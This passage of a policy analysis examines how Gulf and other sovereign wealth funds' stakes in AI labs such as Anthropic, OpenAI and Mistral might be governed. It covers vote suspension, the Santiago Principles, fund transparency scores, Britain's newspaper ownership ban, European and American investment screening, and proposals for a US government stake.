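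Shareholders usually agree that a company should raise its share price, because most of them gain from the company only through that price. But a shareholder who owns a tavern across the street from the company's factory may want to keep the factory open even if it loses money. A state that invests in a lab can also have interests outside the company. Suppose its fund owns 2% of a lab and persuades it to put a data centre in the fund's country, which lowers the lab's value by $500 million. The fund loses $10 million and the other shareholders lose $490 million. If the country gains $100 million from the data centre, the state is still $90 million better off.

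Gilson and Milhaupt did not think disclosure could solve the problem of state influence. A fund can truthfully say that it invests only for profit, but its government can change that goal at any time. They doubted that the managers of a state fund would refuse to listen to a senior official who called with advice.

Suspending a foreign state fund's votes means the host government doesn't have to judge the fund's motives, and the fund's government doesn't have to defend them. A fund that wants only profit loses nothing, because it buys and sells shares at the full price, while one that wants influence gets less of it and may decide not to invest.

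The professors accepted that a state could still influence a company that hoped for more of its money. They expected disclosure rules for listed companies to expose large deals of this kind. That is a reasonable answer for Anthropic and SpaceX, but not for OpenAI, which is still private. They also accepted that a government could seek favours through its other companies, as customers or joint venture partners. Abu Dhabi could do this through G42.

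A more basic problem is that the case for suspending a fund's votes assumes its informal influence depends on those votes, because managers listen to shareholders who could help replace them. No Gulf fund could help replace Amodei, Altman or Musk, so any influence the funds have over them must come from something else. Suspending the funds' votes would also make everyone else's votes count for slightly more, which at Anthropic and SpaceX would mainly benefit the founders.

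Rose, in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance*, points out that state funds other than Norway's hardly take part in governing American companies. Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal to stop state funds from voting would therefore affect Norway's fund, which votes openly, but change little for the others. The consultancy Morrow Sodali, in *The corporate governance of sovereign wealth funds*, adds that a large shareholder that doesn't vote can weaken oversight, because a more active investor might have used those votes. Gilson and Milhaupt expected other countries to retaliate against American public funds such as CalPERS, the Californian pension fund, which has pressed foreign companies to improve their governance, but they considered this a modest drawback. Congress never adopted the proposal.

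### The Santiago Principles and transparency scores

In October 2008 a group of sovereign wealth funds responded to the same controversy with a voluntary code, the Santiago Principles, which contains 24 statements of good practice on a fund's legal basis, governance and investments. Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds assess themselves against the code every three years and publish the results, according to the forum's *Santiago Principles*. The forum's *Our Members* page lists Mubadala, QIA and Oman's fund, but not MGX or PIF.

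One of the Santiago Principles asks sovereign wealth funds to protect the financial value of their investments when they use their shareholder rights. Another asks them to disclose any non-financial reasons for their decisions, which could arguably permit some strategic investing as long as the fund announces the policy, according to *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* (2013). Nobody audits or scores the funds' self-assessments, and members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds now manage only about half of all sovereign wealth, down from 75% in 2008, according to Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025).

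Global SWF, a research firm, publishes its own scores. It bases them on 25 yes-or-no questions about governance, sustainability and resilience, which it answers from public information.

| Fund | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | 100% |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 92% |
| ADQ (Abu Dhabi) | 72% |
| ADIA (Abu Dhabi) | 56% |
| Average of all 200 funds | 61% |

The Abu Dhabi scores come from EnterpriseAM, a business news service. PIF reached 100% after it began issuing annual updates on its environmental and social policies. A year later it was no longer among the nine funds with perfect scores, according to Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026). Global SWF says no fund pays to be rated, though 45 of the 200 funds have bought its data or training.

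PIF received a perfect score even though the crown prince chaired the fund throughout, so these ratings are a poor measure of political independence. When PIF bought the English football club Newcastle United, it gave assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club. But in a later American lawsuit over golf, Roll writes, PIF's governor resisted a subpoena by arguing that the fund was an instrument of the Saudi state and entitled to sovereign immunity. A lab that accepts a fund's promise of independence should therefore ask it to waive immunity in the contract, so that a court could enforce the promise.

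### Britain's law on foreign states and newspapers

Britain has gone further than any voluntary code, but only for the press. RedBird IMI, a joint venture that got about three-quarters of its money from Abu Dhabi, tried to buy the Telegraph newspaper group. After Members of Parliament objected, the government introduced a ban that lets ministers block or reverse a foreign state's acquisition of ownership, influence or control, according to Linklaters' *UK prohibits foreign state ownership of UK newspapers*. The deal fell through, and the law took effect from 13 March 2024.

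The ban covers every foreign state, so Parliament did not have to decide whether Abu Dhabi was a friend or an autocracy. Hansard (2025), the parliamentary record, records wide cross-party support for the principle that even long-standing allies should not influence a newspaper's policy.

The UK government had to decide how much passive investment to allow. It first proposed letting state investors own up to 5% of a newspaper, then raised the limit to 15%. Other newspaper owners had reportedly lobbied for a higher limit, according to *UK government to allow foreign states 15% stake in British newspapers* (Harding, 2025) in The National, which IMI owns. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, defended the change by saying that "news organisations must be able to raise vital funding" (*UK to let foreign states own a 15% stake in British newspapers*, Business Day, 2025).

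Under rules the UK Parliament passed in July 2025, a state investor that owns up to 15% of a newspaper must have no right or ability to appoint its directors or influence its policy, directly or indirectly. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that any large investor could be so passive. "Traffic humps are passive, but they certainly change the way we drive," he told the House of Lords, as quoted by Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site.

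The first version of the rules would also have let four unrelated states each buy 15% of a UK newspaper and together own 60%. The government considered this unlikely but proposed limiting all state investors to a combined 15%, as CMS's *Further reforms to foreign state investment rules for UK newspapers* describes. In December 2025, ministers asked the Lords to approve the second set of rules.

If the United States applied the same law to Anthropic, the 15% limit would probably not affect anyone, since MGX owns perhaps 2%. The ban on indirect influence would matter more, because it is broader than the CFIUS test and might cover the "soft power" that worried Amodei. But it would be hard to enforce, because few outsiders would notice if a lab quietly chose a different data centre site, whereas anyone can read what a newspaper prints.

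The British experience also suggests that governments are likely to loosen limits when an industry needs money. The Telegraph was worth hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas AI labs are raising tens of billions of dollars, so a law that kept state investors out of them would face much heavier lobbying.

### How would Europe treat a stake in Mistral?

Outside the newspaper industry, British and European governments rely on investment screening. A hypothetical example is MGX seeking shares in Mistral, the French lab that already plans to use MGX's campus near Paris.

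Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must get approval before its stake passes 25% in a company that does certain kinds of AI work in Britain. Ministers can also call in a smaller purchase for review, up to five years after the deal, if it gives the investor "material influence" over the company's policy. The Act applies to both British and foreign investors, and it can apply to purchases of a French company that operates in Britain or has customers there.

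France would have the main say. Its rules require approval when an investor from outside Europe takes control of a sensitive French company or acquires more than 25% of its votes, or more than 10% if the company is listed.

| MGX's stake in Mistral, while unlisted | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, no special rights | Very unlikely to be reviewable | No approval needed |
| 10%, with a director | Ministers could call it in | Approval needed only if it gives control |
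| 26% of the votes | Approval needed if Mistral's British work is on the list | Approval very probably needed |

EU governments and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2025 on revised rules that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive technologies, including AI. The rules also cover purchases a foreign investor makes through a European subsidiary. They are aimed at investors who gain a lasting role in running a company, so they would probably not cover the 2% stake. Each country would still make its own final decision.

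Roll recounts that in 2023 the European Court of Auditors doubted that EU screening was effective, partly because national procedures and resources differed so much. The revised rules address part of that criticism, but neither they nor the old rules would do much about MGX's part-ownership of the data centre where Mistral gets priority access.

### Disclosure and review in the United States

The Trump administration's main change, the Known Investor Program, would speed up reviews but not extend them to more stakes. Disclosure rules also weakened in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their real owners to the government. Democratic senators want CFIUS to examine more Gulf deals, as they showed over Paramount. Their party will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto any bill it passes.

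A disclosure law could require frontier labs to name every state-linked shareholder whose stake exceeds a set size. A percentage threshold would work badly because the labs are so valuable. Even a 0.5% threshold, a tenth of the current one, would miss HUMAIN's 0.23% of SpaceX, worth about $4.1 billion at the listing price. A $1 billion threshold would catch it. This would cost the labs little, and the public would no longer have to estimate MGX's stake from a spokesperson's remark about profits.

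Congress could also let CFIUS review any state purchase of that size in a frontier lab, whatever rights came with it. This would be more burdensome, because a full review can take longer than the three months between Anthropic's private rounds in February and May 2026. The shorter declaration would be easier to fit into a funding round. But if a purchase came with no special rights to remove, officials might have little to negotiate except promises that are hard to monitor.

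### Should Washington own part of the labs?

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in leading AI companies, so that the American public "essentially becomes a partner". White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% government stake. A month later Altman was reportedly suggesting that all the leading labs give the government a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

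Supporters of a US government stake in AI labs argue mainly that the public should share in AI's profits. Such a stake would do little to limit foreign influence. If a lab created new shares to give the government 5%, a Gulf fund's 2% stake would shrink to 1.9%. Donating the shares would also bring the lab no cash, so it would need Gulf investors as much as before. The government could replace those investors only by paying for its shares. It planned to do that at GlobalFoundries, the chipmaker that Mubadala long controlled, by providing a grant in return for a reported 1% stake.

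Government ownership would also create the conflict of interest that private ownership is supposed to avoid. The American government can already restrict a lab's exports, investigate it and buy its products, so it has far more power over Anthropic than Abu Dhabi does. A stake would give it a financial reason to avoid rules that lower a lab's value. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $6.25 billion. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may want the arrangement as insurance against regulation.

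An independent fund, modelled on Norway's or Singapore's and holding no votes, would reduce the risk of political interference. The government would still have an interest in a high share price, particularly if voters came to expect an annual dividend.

### The case against tighter rules

In *The Regulation of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Epstein and Rose (2009) argued that those who want new rules should have to prove the need for them. They wrote that state funds had so far been "model investors", that existing safeguards reduced the risk, and that needless restrictions could drive the funds elsewhere or make their governments hostile. Since then, researchers have found some signs that state shareholders bring business ties and worse performance, but no one has publicly shown a Gulf fund misusing a stake in an AI lab.

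Restrictions would also make capital more expensive, since having fewer bidders usually lowers the share price. The cost would be small for Anthropic, whose listing attracted far more buyers than it needed, and larger for OpenAI, which has struggled to raise money.

Gulf funds have other places to invest. According to Global SWF, they committed a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with almost half going to the United States, followed by China and Britain. Rules that drove them out of American labs might send some of their money to Chinese ones. Milder rules probably would not, because a fund that accepted non-voting shares in Paramount is unlikely to give up investing in Anthropic just because it cannot send a board observer.

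Strict limits would probably push state money into less visible funds. According to Roll, Gulf states already invest in Israel mostly through private equity and venture capital firms, which keeps the holdings largely out of public view. They could do the same with AI labs. The state would usually lose direct contact with the lab's executives, which is partly the rules' purpose, but the public would know less about who profits. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover large investors in venture funds as well as direct shareholders.

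Critics of Gulf investment also risk a double standard, because Singapore's GIC, another autocracy's fund, has invested in Anthropic. A rule limited to the Gulf would be hard to justify, and one based on democracy ratings would change whenever the ratings did. Britain avoided these problems by covering all foreign states, which meant treating Norway like Abu Dhabi. Equal treatment does little harm when the rules concern disclosure, observers and technical information, because an investor interested only in returns gives up very little. It does more harm with a ban on voting or a tight ownership cap, which would also exclude some of the investors that labs have least reason to fear.
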